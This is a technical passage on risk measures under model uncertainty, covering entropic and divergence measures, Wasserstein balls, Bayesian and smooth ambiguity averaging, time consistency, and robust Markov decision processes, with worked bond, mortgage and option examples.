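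The entropic risk measure has the penalty H(Q|P)/θ, where θ is a positive number. A larger θ makes alternative models cheaper and so gives a higher risk. The worst case has a simple formula:

$$\rho_\theta(L)=\sup_Q\Big\{E_Q[L]-\tfrac{1}{\theta}H(Q|P)\Big\}=\frac{1}{\theta}\log E_P\big[e^{\theta L}\big].$$

To derive it, define a tilted model Q\* that multiplies the probability of each state by a factor growing exponentially with the loss:

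$$\frac{dQ^*}{dP}=\frac{e^{\theta L}}{E_P[e^{\theta L}]}.$$

Writing log(dQ/dP) as log(dQ/dQ\*) + log(dQ\*/dP) and averaging under Q gives

$$E_Q[L]-\tfrac{1}{\theta}H(Q|P)=\tfrac{1}{\theta}\log E_P\big[e^{\theta L}\big]-\tfrac{1}{\theta}H(Q|Q^*).$$

Only the last term depends on Q. It is never positive and equals zero when Q = Q\*, so Q\* is the worst model, and the remaining term is the risk.

With θ = 0.05, the bond that loses 100 with probability 4% has e^{θL} equal to e⁵, or about 148.4, in default and 1 otherwise. The expected value of e^{θL} is 0.96 + 0.04 × 148.4 = 6.90, so the risk is 20 × log 6.90 = 38.6. Under the tilted model, the default probability is 5.94/6.90, or 86%, and the expected loss is 86.1. Subtracting the penalty of 47.5 gives 38.6 again.

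| Position | Expected loss | Entropic risk, θ = 0.05 | Default probability in the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of a bond | 0.4 | 0.5 | 6.4% |
| One bond | 4 | 38.6 | 86.1% |
| Two bonds, same company | 8 | 135.6 | 99.9% |
| One bond from each company | 8 | 77.2 | 86.1% for each |

Doubling the bond multiplies its risk by about 3.5. For a tenth of a bond, raising the assumed default probability adds too little to the expected loss to justify the penalty, so the risk is close to the expected loss. As the position shrinks further, the risk per bond falls towards the expected loss of 4. The coherent measure that Lacker recovers for small positions is therefore just the expected loss here, which offers no protection against a wrong model. For large positions, the risk is close to the full loss, because the penalty for treating default as certain never exceeds 64.4. The entropic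 risk of ten bonds from one company is 935.6 out of a possible 1,000.

Because the entropic measure is not subadditive, two branches of a bank that each hold one bond from the same company set aside 77.2 in total, while the bank as a whole needs 135.6 (third row). The measure still ranks the positions sensibly, since the mixed pair needs much less capital than the concentrated one.

### A charge or a limit

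The entropic risk of a pool of independent positions is the sum of their individual entropic risks, as the last row of the table illustrates. Föllmer and Knispel point out that the capital per position therefore does not fall as the pool grows. An insurer covering 10,000 independent bonds would need about 386,000 in capital, although the expected loss is 40,000 and would be only 60,000 if the true default probability were 6%.

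The paper compares this with a coherent measure that limits relative entropy instead of penalising it. Its scenario set contains every model Q with H(Q|P) ≤ c, all without penalty. With c = 3, roughly the smallest limit that allows every model in the scenario set of the 95% ES, the default probability of a single bond can rise to 97%. For the pool of 10,000 bonds, the limit applies to all the bonds together, and the capital per bond falls to about 4.5.

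Neither figure suits an insurer that worries about a 6% default rate. The penalty leads to an 86% default probability for every bond, because distorting each bond's probability raises the expected loss by more than the penalty it adds. The limit allows a rate of only about 4.5%, because moving all 10,000 bonds to 6% has a total relative entropy of about 45. Someone who uses relative entropy must therefore decide how the penalty or the limit should change with the size of the problem, because the formula does not determine this.

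### Heavy tails

The entropic measure can also be infinite. Suppose a loss L is lognormal and its logarithm has a standard normal distribution, which gives L a median of 1 and a mean of about 1.65. Large losses become rarer roughly at the rate exp(−(log x)²/2), but e^{θx} grows much faster than this rate shrinks. The expected value of e^{θL}, and so the entropic measure, is therefore infinite for every positive θ.

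The dual form makes the reason clearer. Under a second model R, the chance of losing more than x is 1/x for every x above 1. R has an infinite expected loss, but its relative entropy from the lognormal is only about 0.92. A mixture of the two that gives R a weight of one in a million also has an infinite expected loss, and its relative entropy is below one in a million. With θ = 0.05, the penalty is less than 0.00002, so the expected loss minus the penalty is still infinite. A limit on relative entropy fails in the same way. *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) proves that for lognormal and other heavy-tailed reference models, any limit above zero allows some models with an infinite expected loss.

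The problem does not arise for bounded or normally distributed losses. For a normal loss with mean μ and variance σ², the entropic risk is μ + θσ²/2, and the worst model is a normal distribution with a higher mean. For an exponentially distributed loss, the risk is finite only if θ is below one divided by the mean. But heavy tails are common in practice. Kruse and colleagues note that the lognormal is a default choice for modelling losses under the Basel III rules for banks and the Solvency II rules for insurers.

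A finite sample cannot by itself show that the entropic risk is infinite, because the sample has a largest loss and any estimate computed from it is therefore finite. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) therefore begins by assuming tails light enough for the entropic risk to be finite. Another remedy is to cut off the reference model at some maximum loss, but the result then depends on the cut-off, which Kruse and colleagues consider somewhat arbitrary.

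The 95% ES of the lognormal loss above is finite, at about 8.6, because ES excludes the mixture with R, which exceeds the cap of 20 on dQ/dP far out in the tail. But the cap also makes ES rely on P for the shape of the tail.

### Other penalties

Relative entropy belongs to a family of penalties of the form E_P[g(dQ/dP)], where g is a convex function. Föllmer and Knispel call the results divergence risk measures. All of them can be computed without searching over models, from

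$$\rho(L)=\inf_z\{z+E_P[g^*(L-z)]\},\qquad g^*(y)=\sup_{x>0}\{xy-g(x)\}.$$

As in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for ES, z acts as a cash reserve, and g\* sets the cost of losses relative to it. If g is zero up to 20 and infinite above that, g\*(y) is 20 times the positive part of y, and the formula gives the 95% ES. If g(x) = (x log x)/θ, the cost grows exponentially, which gives the entropic measure. A penalty of Var_P(dQ/dP)/(2θ) gives the expected loss plus θ/2 times the variance, provided the loss never falls more than 1/θ below its mean.

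Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle had derived the same formula differently in the 1980s, using what they later called the optimised certainty equivalent. It values an uncertain future income for a person who can take part of it now as a fixed amount and keep the uncertain remainder. The income is worth as much as the best such split. Apart from the sign, this value is a divergence risk measure.

Choosing g also means choosing which tails the alternative models may have. Kruse and colleagues show that penalties based on powers of dQ/dP suit a reference model whose tail follows a power law. These penalties are too strict around a lognormal model, because they admit slightly wider lognormals but no power laws. For such cases, Kruse and colleagues construct penalties that grow faster than relative entropy but more slowly than any power of dQ/dP with an exponent above one. The analyst specifies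 the heaviest power-law tail to allow for, and the worst case stays finite. They apply the method to the severity of solar flares, which matters for the safety of spacecraft crews. With their reference model for one flare event, relative entropy would give an infinite worst case.

### Fear of a wrong model, or dislike of losses?

Economists use the same formulas to describe how people choose. The macroeconomists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed in 2001 that a decision maker who distrusts a model q should rank actions by

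$$\min_p\big\{E_p[u]+\tfrac{1}{\theta}H(p|q)\big\},$$

where u is utility, so larger is better. They called these multiplier preferences and wrote θ for what is here 1/θ. Strzalecki (2008), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes the formula as a game in which "Nature" picks the probabilities that hurt the decision maker most, but pays more for those further from q. If loss is negative utility, the formula is the entropic risk measure with its sign reversed.

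*Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2006) replaces relative entropy with a general penalty c(p) and identifies the axioms on choices that lead to it. These variational preferences correspond to convex risk measures, just as Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule corresponds to coherent ones. Gilboa and Schmeidler assume certainty independence, which means that mixing two bets with the same sure prize, in the same proportion, does not change which bet is preferred. Maccheroni and colleagues require only that, for a given proportion, the preference does not depend on which sure prize is used. It may still depend on the proportion, which changes how much is at stake.

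Strzalecki raises a difficulty for the entropic case. The formula (1/θ) log E_P[e^{θL}] contains no model except P. Someone who trusts P completely, but whose dislike of a loss x grows like e^{θx}, would rank every position as this formula does, and would find a sure loss of 38.6 as bad as the bond. Nobody could tell from choices among such positions alone whether the person fears that the 4% is wrong or simply hates large losses.

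For the same reason, the entropic measure cannot distinguish well-founded probabilities from guesses. Like every divergence risk measure, it is law-invariant, meaning it depends only on the distribution of losses under P. A bond whose 4% default probability comes from decades of records needs the same 38.6 as one whose 4% is an analyst's guess, unless someone sets a different θ for each.

Strzalecki's solution is to include bets with known odds and apply the penalty only to the others. In Ellsberg's experiment, a person who values money in proportion to its amount would pay 50 dollars for a bet on red from the urn with 50 red and 50 black balls. With θ = 0.005 and a reference model that treats the colours as equally likely, the same person would pay about 43.80 dollars for a bet on red from the urn of unknown composition. We can calculate θ from the gap between the two prices, which would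 be zero for someone who fully trusted the reference model.

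## Does a set of scenario probabilities capture what we do not know about the model?

The formula for a convex risk measure takes a worst case over many probability models and discounts the less credible ones. Föllmer and Knispel write that "model uncertainty is taken into account explicitly" in this way. *On σ−additive robust representation of convex risk measures for unbounded financial positions* (Krätschmer, 2007) gives the natural interpretation, in which an investor considers several possible market models and attaches a penalty to each. Its version of the representation theorem does not need a reference model.

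The theorem alone does not justify this reading, because it yields a scenario set whether or not anyone finds the models in it plausible. In *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, Breuer and Csiszár (2013) say that the axioms give "no hint" of how to choose the set. So whether a risk measure deals with model uncertainty depends on where its scenario set comes from, and for the measures in common use, the set comes from the reference model P.

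### One model and its reweightings

Expected shortfall (ES) and the entropic risk measure are both law-invariant: they depend only on the distribution of losses under P, and their scenario sets contain only reweightings of P. Shigeo Kusuoka proved in 2001 that ES is the building block of every law-invariant coherent risk measure. If P allows a continuous range of outcomes, each such measure has the form

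$$\rho(L)=\sup_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}}\int_{[0,1)}\mathrm{ES}_{\alpha}(L)\,\mu(d\alpha).$$

Each μ distributes a total weight of 1 over the confidence levels, and ES at level 0 is the expected loss. The bond that loses 100 with probability 4% has an expected loss of 4 and a 95% ES of 80, so putting half the weight on level 0 and half on 95% gives 42. The family also includes the expected value of the larger of two independent draws of the loss, which is 7.84 for this bond. In the convex case, each μ also has a penalty.

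Law-invariance makes a risk measure practical, because an analyst needs only one distribution, which past losses may be enough to estimate. It also gives sensible rankings. If L has a lower ES than M at every confidence level, no law-invariant convex measure ranks L as riskier. Föllmer and Knispel point out that this condition holds exactly when every risk-averse person who maximises expected utility would accept L in place of M.

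A drawback of law-invariant measures, including the entropic measure, is that they treat all of P's probabilities as equally trustworthy. Föllmer and Knispel report that a convex measure is law-invariant exactly when the penalty for a model Q depends only on the distribution of the density dQ/dP under P. Suppose P gives a 4% probability both to a default and to one section of a fair lottery wheel with 25 equal sections. The penalty for doubling the default probability must then equal the penalty for doubling the probability of that section. Someone who trusts the wheel's probability more than the default's cannot express this difference with a law-invariant measure.

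### Outcomes that the model rules out

A lender might have mortgages in four regions and use a model in which house prices can fall in at most one of them next year. The model gives each region a 5% chance of a fall, which would cost the lender 10. A fall in all four regions would cost 100, but the model gives it a probability of zero. This example simplifies an assumption that played a part in the mortgage losses of 2008.

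The lender's 95% ES is 10. Raising the confidence level to 99.9% leaves it at 10, and the entropic risk never exceeds 10 for any θ, because reweighting P cannot raise a probability of zero. Giving a nationwide fall a probability of 0.1% instead of zero would raise the 95% ES only to 11.8.

A model can rule out an event that nobody has judged impossible. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) explains that the reference model is typically the empirical distribution, which spreads all the probability over past observations. Anything that has not yet happened then has a probability of zero. But an event with a 3% chance each year has about a 5% chance of never occurring in 100 independent years.

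Continuous-time models of share prices have a subtler form of the problem. A continuous price path determines its volatility exactly, so two models with different volatilities give probability one to sets of paths that don't overlap, and the relative entropy between the models is infinite. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) concludes that a limit on relative entropy around such a model admits only models with the same volatility. The limit therefore offers no protection against a wrong volatility, which is a major concern for options traders.

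The loss function can be wrong as well. Breuer and Csiszár distinguish errors in the probabilities of events from errors in the function that turns events into losses, and their method covers only the first kind. If the function assigns a loss of 10 to a fall in one region that would cost the lender 25, changing the probability of the fall does not correct the mistake.

### Several rival models

One remedy is to calculate the risk under several reference models and take the largest result. Föllmer and Knispel show that the measure then remains convex but is usually no longer law-invariant. The insurer with 10,000 independent bonds needed capital of only about 4.5 per bond under a relative-entropy limit of 3 around the 4% model. Applying the same limit around every default probability from 4% to 6% raises this to about 6.6. As the pool grows, the capital per bond approaches 6, the largest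 expected loss per bond under any of the reference models.

Someone still has to choose the models. In options markets, prices provide some evidence about which to choose. An option is a contract whose payoff depends on the future price of an asset, such as a share. The market sets the prices of heavily traded options, and traders use models to value the rest. *Model Uncertainty and Its Impact on the Pricing of Derivative Instruments* (Cont, 2006) proposes two measures of model uncertainty, one based on a coherent risk measure and the other on a convex one.

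For the coherent version, Cont admits only models that reproduce the market prices of the heavily traded options, to within the gap between buying and selling quotes. The model uncertainty of any other contract is the difference between its highest and lowest values under these models. In one example, the share price can jump in one model and moves continuously in the other. A standard call option, the right to buy the share at a fixed price, is worth 3.54 in both models. A "knock-out" call, which becomes worthless if the share price reaches 110, is worth 2.73 in the continuous model and 1.63 in the jump model, a difference of 1.10, or 40% of the higher value. The standard call has no model uncertainty by this measure, even though its buyer can lose the whole purchase price.

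The convex version also allows models that misprice the heavily traded options, but it subtracts each model's pricing error from the value it gives. This penalty is measured against market prices, unlike a θ that an analyst picks. At least one model must still fit those prices.

Market prices therefore determine how seriously to take each model, but the analyst decides which models to consider. Cont thinks this choice is easier for options than for macroeconomics, because traders have settled on a few standard models for each type of asset. The approach is harder to transfer to fields without traded benchmarks. Cont warns that even for options, such measures can range from zero to infinity if there are no benchmark prices.

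### Balls around a reference model

Without market prices, a common approach is to consider every model within a certain distance of P, a set called a ball. Glasserman and Xu (2014), in *Robust risk measurement and model risk*, look for the largest error in measured risk that a limited deviation from a baseline model could cause. The usual measure of deviation is relative entropy or another divergence.

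Breuer and Csiszár give formulas for the worst case under many divergences, but concede that the radius of the ball "has to be chosen by hand", like the confidence level of ES. The choice of divergence is also open. Certain axioms single out relative entropy for statistical inference, but Breuer and Csiszár know of none that do so for measuring risk.

Data can determine the radius if the only concern is sampling error. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) relies on a standard statistical result for this. Suppose n independent observations fall into m categories, and P consists of the observed frequencies. For relative entropy, the radius is

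$$r=\frac{\chi^2_{m-1,\,0.95}}{2n},$$

where the numerator is the 95% quantile of the chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. When n is large, the ball contains the true distribution with a probability of about 95%. With two categories, the numerator is 3.84. If 4 of 100 bonds defaulted, the radius is 0.019, and the ball allows default probabilities of up to about 8.4%. If 400 of 10,000 defaulted, it allows only about 4.4%.

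This method assumes that future bonds will default at the same rate as past ones, so it offers no protection if the economy changes. A category with no observations also still has probability zero under every distribution in the ball.

Some divergences do allow new outcomes. Total variation, for example, is the amount of probability that has to move to turn P into Q. In the mortgage example, the expected loss under P is 2, and moving 1% of probability from "no fall" to a nationwide fall raises it to 3. However, total variation does not depend on how far the probability moves. If the outcomes included a catastrophe with a loss of 10,000, the worst model would move the 1% there, and the expected loss would be 102.

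The Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far the probability moves. If d measures the distance between two outcomes, then

$$W(P,Q)=\min E[d(X,Y)],$$

where the minimum is over all ways of drawing an outcome X from P and an outcome Y from Q together. Blanchet and Murthy use this distance, and a more general family of transport costs, because the resulting balls can include outcomes that P rules out.

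Suppose the distance between two outcomes for the lender is the number of regions in which they differ, and that falls in two or three regions cost 20 and 30 respectively. Turning a fall in one region into a nationwide fall changes three regions and adds 90 to the loss. Moving 1% of probability in this way therefore uses 0.03 of distance and raises the expected loss by 0.9, from 2 to 2.9. This is the worst case for a radius of 0.03.

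Blanchet and Murthy prove that a search over a single number λ gives the worst case:

$$\sup_{W(P,Q)\le\delta}E_Q[L]=\inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\delta+E_P\Big[\sup_y\{L(y)-\lambda d(X,y)\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here δ is the radius, and λ is the penalty per unit of distance. With λ = 30, changing a one-region fall into a nationwide fall adds 90 to the loss and 90 to the penalty, so the net change is zero. Changing no fall into a nationwide fall adds 100 to the loss but 120 to the penalty. The expectation on the right therefore stays at 2, and adding λδ = 30 × 0.03 gives 2.9.

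The analyst has to choose the distance d as well as the radius. If a nationwide fall were ten times as far from a one-region fall, the same radius would allow only a tenth as much probability to move from the one-region fall to the nationwide one.

Blanchet and Murthy suggest a way to set the radius when a detailed model exists but is hard to compute with. In their example, a car insurer has enough claims data to build a detailed model of its reserves, but calculates its probability of ruin with a simpler random process. The Wasserstein distance between the two models is the smallest average distance between their outcomes over all ways of drawing them together, so any one way gives an upper bound. The insurer can therefore run both models on the same random inputs and use the average distance between the results as the radius. This radius covers the error from simplification, but not errors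 in the detailed model itself.

Kuhn and colleagues write that if the reference model approaches the truth as data accumulate and the radius shrinks to zero, the worst-case expected loss approaches the expected loss under the true distribution. Early work instead used sets containing every distribution with a given mean and variance. These sets cannot shrink to a single model, so they keep implausible distributions no matter how much data there is.

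Wasserstein balls are also easier to combine than divergence balls. *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift* (2024) uses the overlap of two Wasserstein balls around different estimates of the same distribution. It avoids standard divergences because divergence balls may not overlap when the estimates put probability on different outcomes. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) combines sets of different types, including divergence and Wasserstein balls.

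### Averaging over models

A Bayesian would weight each model by its probability and take an average instead of a worst case. The analyst sets the initial weights by judgement. After each observation, the analyst multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose the lender adds a nationwide model, which gives a 5% probability each year to a fall in all four regions and keeps the other outcomes in the same proportions as in the regional model. If both models start with a weight of 50%, 76 years without a nationwide fall reduce the nationwide model's weight to about 2%. A single nationwide fall would raise it to 100%, because the regional model gives that outcome zero probability.

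| Method | Expected loss | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|
| Regional model only | 2.0 | 10 |
| Average with 2% weight on the nationwide model | 2.1 | 11.8 |
| Worst case over the two models | 6.9 | 100 |

Averaging gives a nationwide fall a probability of 0.1% instead of zero. The average is above zero whenever at least one model with a positive weight gives the event a positive probability. *Risk measures under model uncertainty* (2022) studies averages in which the weights represent a regulator's beliefs. Under strong assumptions, the average can give the same answer as a worst case over almost all the models for some risk measures that use a probability model only to determine which events are possible. ES is not one of those measures.

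Ellsberg's two urns are the classic challenge to averaging. A Bayesian's weights on the possible mixes in the unknown urn always average out to a single probability of drawing red, and no single probability fits the common preference for the known urn. Kuhn and colleagues cite evidence of this aversion to unknown odds in insurance and financial markets, and in rhesus macaques choosing between gambles for juice.

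Such evidence shows how people choose but does not establish how they should choose. The statistician Howard Raiffa argued in 1961 that there is no reason to avoid the unknown urn, since tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives an even chance of winning. The argument works for someone who can bet on either colour, but a mortgage lender loses when house prices fall and cannot use a coin toss to choose which side of the bet to take.

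Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a compromise in 2005, the smooth ambiguity model. It keeps the Bayesian weights but gives extra importance to models with bad results. For someone who values money in proportion to its amount, the rule in terms of losses is

$$V(L)=\varphi^{-1}\Big(\sum_i \mu_i\,\varphi\big(E_{Q_i}[L]\big)\Big),$$

where μᵢ is the weight of model Qᵢ and φ is an increasing convex function. If φ is a straight line, V is the Bayesian average. If φ(x) = e^{κx}, the formula is the entropic risk measure applied to the expected losses of the models instead of to the losses themselves. For the lender's two models, κ = 1 gives 3.3. A κ close to zero gives the average of 2.1, and a very large κ gives nearly the worst case of 6.9.

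The smooth model separates how likely each model is from how much a person dislikes not knowing which is right. A worst-case rule combines the two, so a large scenario set may reflect either great ignorance or great caution. But the smooth model requires someone to choose both the weights on the models and φ.

### Can the least plausible model decide?

In the lender's worst case, a model with a weight of 2% determines the whole result. Adding a third model, in which a nationwide fall is certain, would raise the expected loss from 6.9 to 100, however little anyone believed it. Leaving that model out requires a judgement about plausibility, which a worst-case rule was supposed to avoid. The judgement is also crude, because it counts a model just inside the set in full and ignores one just outside. Penalties make the boundary less abrupt, but someone has to decide how large they should be.

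The argument for using the worst case is that the weights are hard to justify. Cont notes that we have little experience to guide how much weight to give a model with randomly changing volatility relative to one with jumps. Evidence can correct bad weights only if the models predict different data. Cont shows a family of volatility models that all fit the market prices of about 150 options on the German DAX share index on 13 June 2001. A Bayesian who relied on those prices alone could not distinguish the models and would be left with the initial weights.

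An average can also hide how much the models disagree. With equal weights on the two models, the knock-out call is worth 2.18, and a bank that sells it at that price undercharges by 0.55 if the continuous model is right. A Bayesian can report the spread between the models alongside the average, but someone still has to decide how much capital to hold against that spread. According to Cont, market participants already average over outcomes within a model and use stress tests to guard against a wrong model.

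This division of labour is reasonable, but where to draw it should depend on the evidence. If the lender had 76 comparable years of data, a pure worst case would ignore most of the information in them. If it had ten years, the nationwide model would still have a weight of about 37%, much of it due to the initial 50%. A worst case is easier to defend then, especially if a loss of 100 would ruin the lender. Either way, someone must first list a nationwide fall among the possible outcomes and estimate what it would cost.

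## Can a worst-case rule be followed consistently over time?

So far, we have applied a risk measure to a loss once, before any news arrives. But a lender learns each year whether house prices fell and can then reassess its remaining losses, and the new assessment may contradict the earlier one.

Suppose next month's news will show which of two equally likely branches the world is on, and ES averages the worst half of outcomes. Position X loses either 10 or 0 on the first branch and either 4 or 0 on the second, with equal chances in each case. Position Y is certain to lose 9 on the first branch and 3 on the second.

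| Position | ES today | ES on the first branch | ES on the second branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Y | 9 | 9 | 3 |

Today, X has four equally likely outcomes, and the worst two, 10 and 4, average 7. Y's worst half is the whole first branch, which averages 9. X therefore looks safer today, but Y will look safer next month whatever the news.

A time-consistent risk measure never does this. If one position will be at least as safe as another in every later situation, it is at least as safe now. Write ρₜ for the risk calculated with the information available at date t. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, show that the condition is equivalent to a recursion:

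$$\rho_t(L)=\rho_t\big(\rho_{t+1}(L)\big).$$

The amount ρₜ₊₁(L) is known at date t + 1, so its risk at that date is the amount itself. L and this amount are therefore equally risky at t + 1, and time consistency requires them to be equally risky at t. The expected loss meets this requirement because the average of the branch averages is the overall average.

Failing the test can cost money. An investor who chooses X today and pays 0.5 next month to exchange it for Y loses 9.5 or 3.5, depending on the branch. Either loss is 0.5 more than if the investor had chosen Y at the start. The investor could promise to keep X, but ES would then rank X as riskier than Y on both branches.

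### Nesting one-step measures

The simplest repair is to use the recursion as a definition, calculating ES on each branch, treating the results as losses, and then calculating today's ES of those losses. For X, the branch figures are 10 and 4, and the worst half gives a nested ES of 10. For Y, they are 9 and 3, which gives 9. Nested ES ranks Y as safer at both dates. Ordinary ES, applied once to the final loss, is a static measure.

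Nesting often makes a measure far more cautious, because the caution compounds. Suppose a firm loses 100 only if three independent events occur one after another, each with probability 5%. The chance of the loss is 1 in 8,000, and the static 95% ES is only 0.25, while the nested 95% ES is 100. The nested calculation works backward from the last step, and at each of the three steps it treats a 5% chance of losing 100 as a certain loss of 100.

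The result also depends on when news arrives. With ES averaging the worst half of outcomes, a 25% chance of losing 10 has a nested ES of 5 if a single announcement settles whether the loss occurs, but 10 if two coin tosses at successive dates settle it. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, call nested measures "typically hard to interpret". The example supports this, since a nested ES can't be described as an average over a stated share of outcomes, as a static ES can.

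Nesting can also make a measure less cautious. *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) gives an example, restated here as losses, with two equally likely branches. On the first, the position loses 10 with probability 0.6% and 7.5 with probability 2%. On the second, it loses 10 with probability 0.9%. The 99% ES is 9 on either branch, so the nested figure is 9, but the static figure is 9.375. The worst 1% of cases on the second branch includes some with no loss. The static measure takes the worst 1% across both branches, so it replaces those cases with losses of 7.5 from the first branch. A supervisor who used the static measure would demand 9.375 today for a position certain to need only 9 at the next date.

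### Scenario sets that fit together

The reversal between X and Y comes from the scenario set. When ES averages the worst half, no model in the set makes an event more than twice as likely as P does. One model in the set puts all the probability on the first branch. Another leaves the branches equally likely but makes the larger loss certain on each. Nested ES takes the branch probabilities from the first model and the probabilities within each branch from the second, so X loses 10 for certain. This combination makes the loss of 10 four times as likely as under P, so today's set excludes it.

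Artzner and colleagues call such a combination pasting. They show that the recursion holds exactly when the scenario set contains every model that can be pasted together from its members, and that the scenario set for ES does not meet this condition.

In economics, Epstein and Schneider (2003) derived the same condition from axioms about preferences in *Recursive multiple-priors*, and called such a set rectangular. A person who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule at every date has dynamically consistent preferences if and only if the set is rectangular and the person updates each model in it separately by Bayes' rule. To build a rectangular set, one chooses any range of probabilities for the next step in each situation, then includes every model that stays within those ranges.

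In *Coherent multiperiod risk adjusted values and Bellman's principle*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2007) extend the theory from a final loss to the whole path of a firm's value. They treat each pair of a date and a state as a single state, which lets them reuse the one-period representation theorem. One measure of this kind averages the lowest value the firm reaches on each path, so it takes account of a near-failure even if the firm later recovers. When the measure comes from a set of models for the underlying states, that set's stability under pasting is again equivalent to time consistency. Both are equivalent to Bellman's principle, which lets one calculate risk backwards from the last date.

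Rectangularity can require a person to give up knowledge. Epstein and Schneider illustrate their condition with an urn of red, blue and green balls, where a person first learns only whether the ball drawn is green. Exactly a third of the balls are red, and nobody knows how the rest divide between blue and green. A bet on "blue or green" wins with probability two thirds. A bet on "red or green" could win with probability as low as one third, so the maxmin rule prefers "blue or green".

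If the ball is green, both bets win. If it is not, red has a probability of at least one third, while blue's could be zero, so the rule now ranks "red or green" higher. Whatever the person learns, the rule ranks that bet at least as high as the other, yet the person rejected it beforehand.

A rectangular set removes the conflict by adding models. One of the original models has no green balls, and another has no blue ones, so any ball in it that is not green must be red. Pasting the two gives an urn with only red balls, which contradicts the one fact the person knew. The worst-case chance of winning with "blue or green" falls from two thirds to zero. Epstein and Schneider concede that dynamic consistency may be limiting, but reply that anyone who drops it has to explain how a person's earlier and later selves settle their disagreements.

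### Why the entropic family is special

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove that only one family of risk measures is both law-invariant and time-consistent. They assume that fresh randomness arrives at every date and that any possible loss, however unlikely, has a positive risk. The family consists of the entropic measures with a constant θ and two limiting cases, the expected loss and the largest possible loss. θ can be negative, but the measure then rewards risk. Only the two limiting cases are coherent, so no other coherent measure, including ES, can have both properties.

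The proof starts from a coin toss that wins or loses a small amount. The risk of this toss fixes a value of θ. Law-invariance implies that every later toss has the same risk, and time consistency allows these risks to be combined backwards to today. A long series of small tosses, with a suitable stopping rule, can approximate any bounded loss, so the risk of one small toss determines the risk of all such losses.

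The entropic measure ranks X as safer than Y today and on both branches when θ = 0.1, and ranks Y as safer throughout when θ = 1. Someone who uses 0.1 today and 1 next month repeats the reversal, ranking X as safer today and Y as safer next month on either branch. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) shows that the entropic measure is time-consistent only if θ stays constant, so a firm cannot plan to become more cautious as it learns more and remain time-consistent.

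Beiglböck and colleagues prove that the restriction to this family already holds with two periods. They also point out that law-invariance is a strong requirement in this setting, because two losses with the same distribution must have the same risk even if one becomes known early and the other late. If the measure may also depend on when news arrives, they show that nested ES qualifies, along with many other nested measures. This dependence on timing therefore allows nested ES to be time-consistent, but also makes it hard to interpret.

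### Decisions in sequence

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a decision maker who acts repeatedly. In each state, the decision maker picks an action, incurs a cost, and moves to a new state. The probability of moving to each new state depends only on the current state and the action. Reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns a policy by trial and error, usually relies on this model.

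In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published a version for transition probabilities that may be wrong, the robust Markov decision process. Each state s and action a has its own set 𝒫(s, a) of possible transition probabilities. The lowest worst-case cost from date t onwards follows from the one for the next date:

$$V_t(s)=\min_a\;\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[c(s,a,s')+V_{t+1}(s')\big].$$

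Here c is the immediate cost and s′ the next state. The calculation works backwards from the last date, which is called dynamic programming. It is valid because the sets are rectangular, which means that the worst case in one state does not restrict the worst case in another. A nested coherent risk measure leads to the same equation, with its one-step scenario sets in place of 𝒫(s, a).

That independence can be unrealistic. Suppose a van crosses a bridge and then a tunnel, and a delay at either costs 10. Either the bridge has a 50% chance of a delay and the tunnel 10%, or the reverse. The expected cost is 6 under either model. A rectangular set also includes the model in which both chances are 50%, so the worst case rises to 10. Sets that keep such links between states are more accurate, but Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed in 2013 that finding the best policy for them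 is computationally intractable in general.

### A decomposition that failed

Many researchers in reinforcement learning prefer the static ES of the total outcome because it is easier to interpret, but dynamic programming does not apply to it directly. Suppose the investor can wait for the news before choosing between X and Y. The best plan is X on the first branch and Y on the second, with an ES of 6.5, the average of 10 and 3. A backward calculation that applies the same ES on each branch leads to Y on both, which has an ES of 9 today.

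One sound method uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which ES is the lowest total cost of a cash reserve and the losses beyond it. The best plan has a reserve of 3. If the investor keeps it at 3 after the news, X has an average excess loss of 3.5 on the first branch and Y has 6, so the investor keeps to the plan and chooses X. On the second branch, X has an average excess loss of 0.5 and Y has none. Over many steps, this method must track accumulated losses, which can take a very large range of values.

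A second method seemed to need less computation. Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler had shown that today's ES is a worst-case weighted average of the ES on each branch, provided that the share of outcomes averaged on a branch changes with the branch's weight. For Y, the worst weighting puts all the weight on the first branch, so the share averaged there doubles from half of the outcomes to all of them. In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues used this result in a dynamic programme that finds the best action for every state and every share. Other researchers built on it, including to plan the motion of automated vehicles.

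*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the programme returns the wrong answer. The objective is the average reward over the worst half of outcomes, and larger is better. There are two equally likely starting states. In the first, a risky action yields −50 with probability 40% and 100 with probability 60%, and a safe action yields 0. The second state always yields 10. The safe policy has a worst-half average of 0 and the risky one has −14, so the best achievable value is 0, but the programme returns 4.

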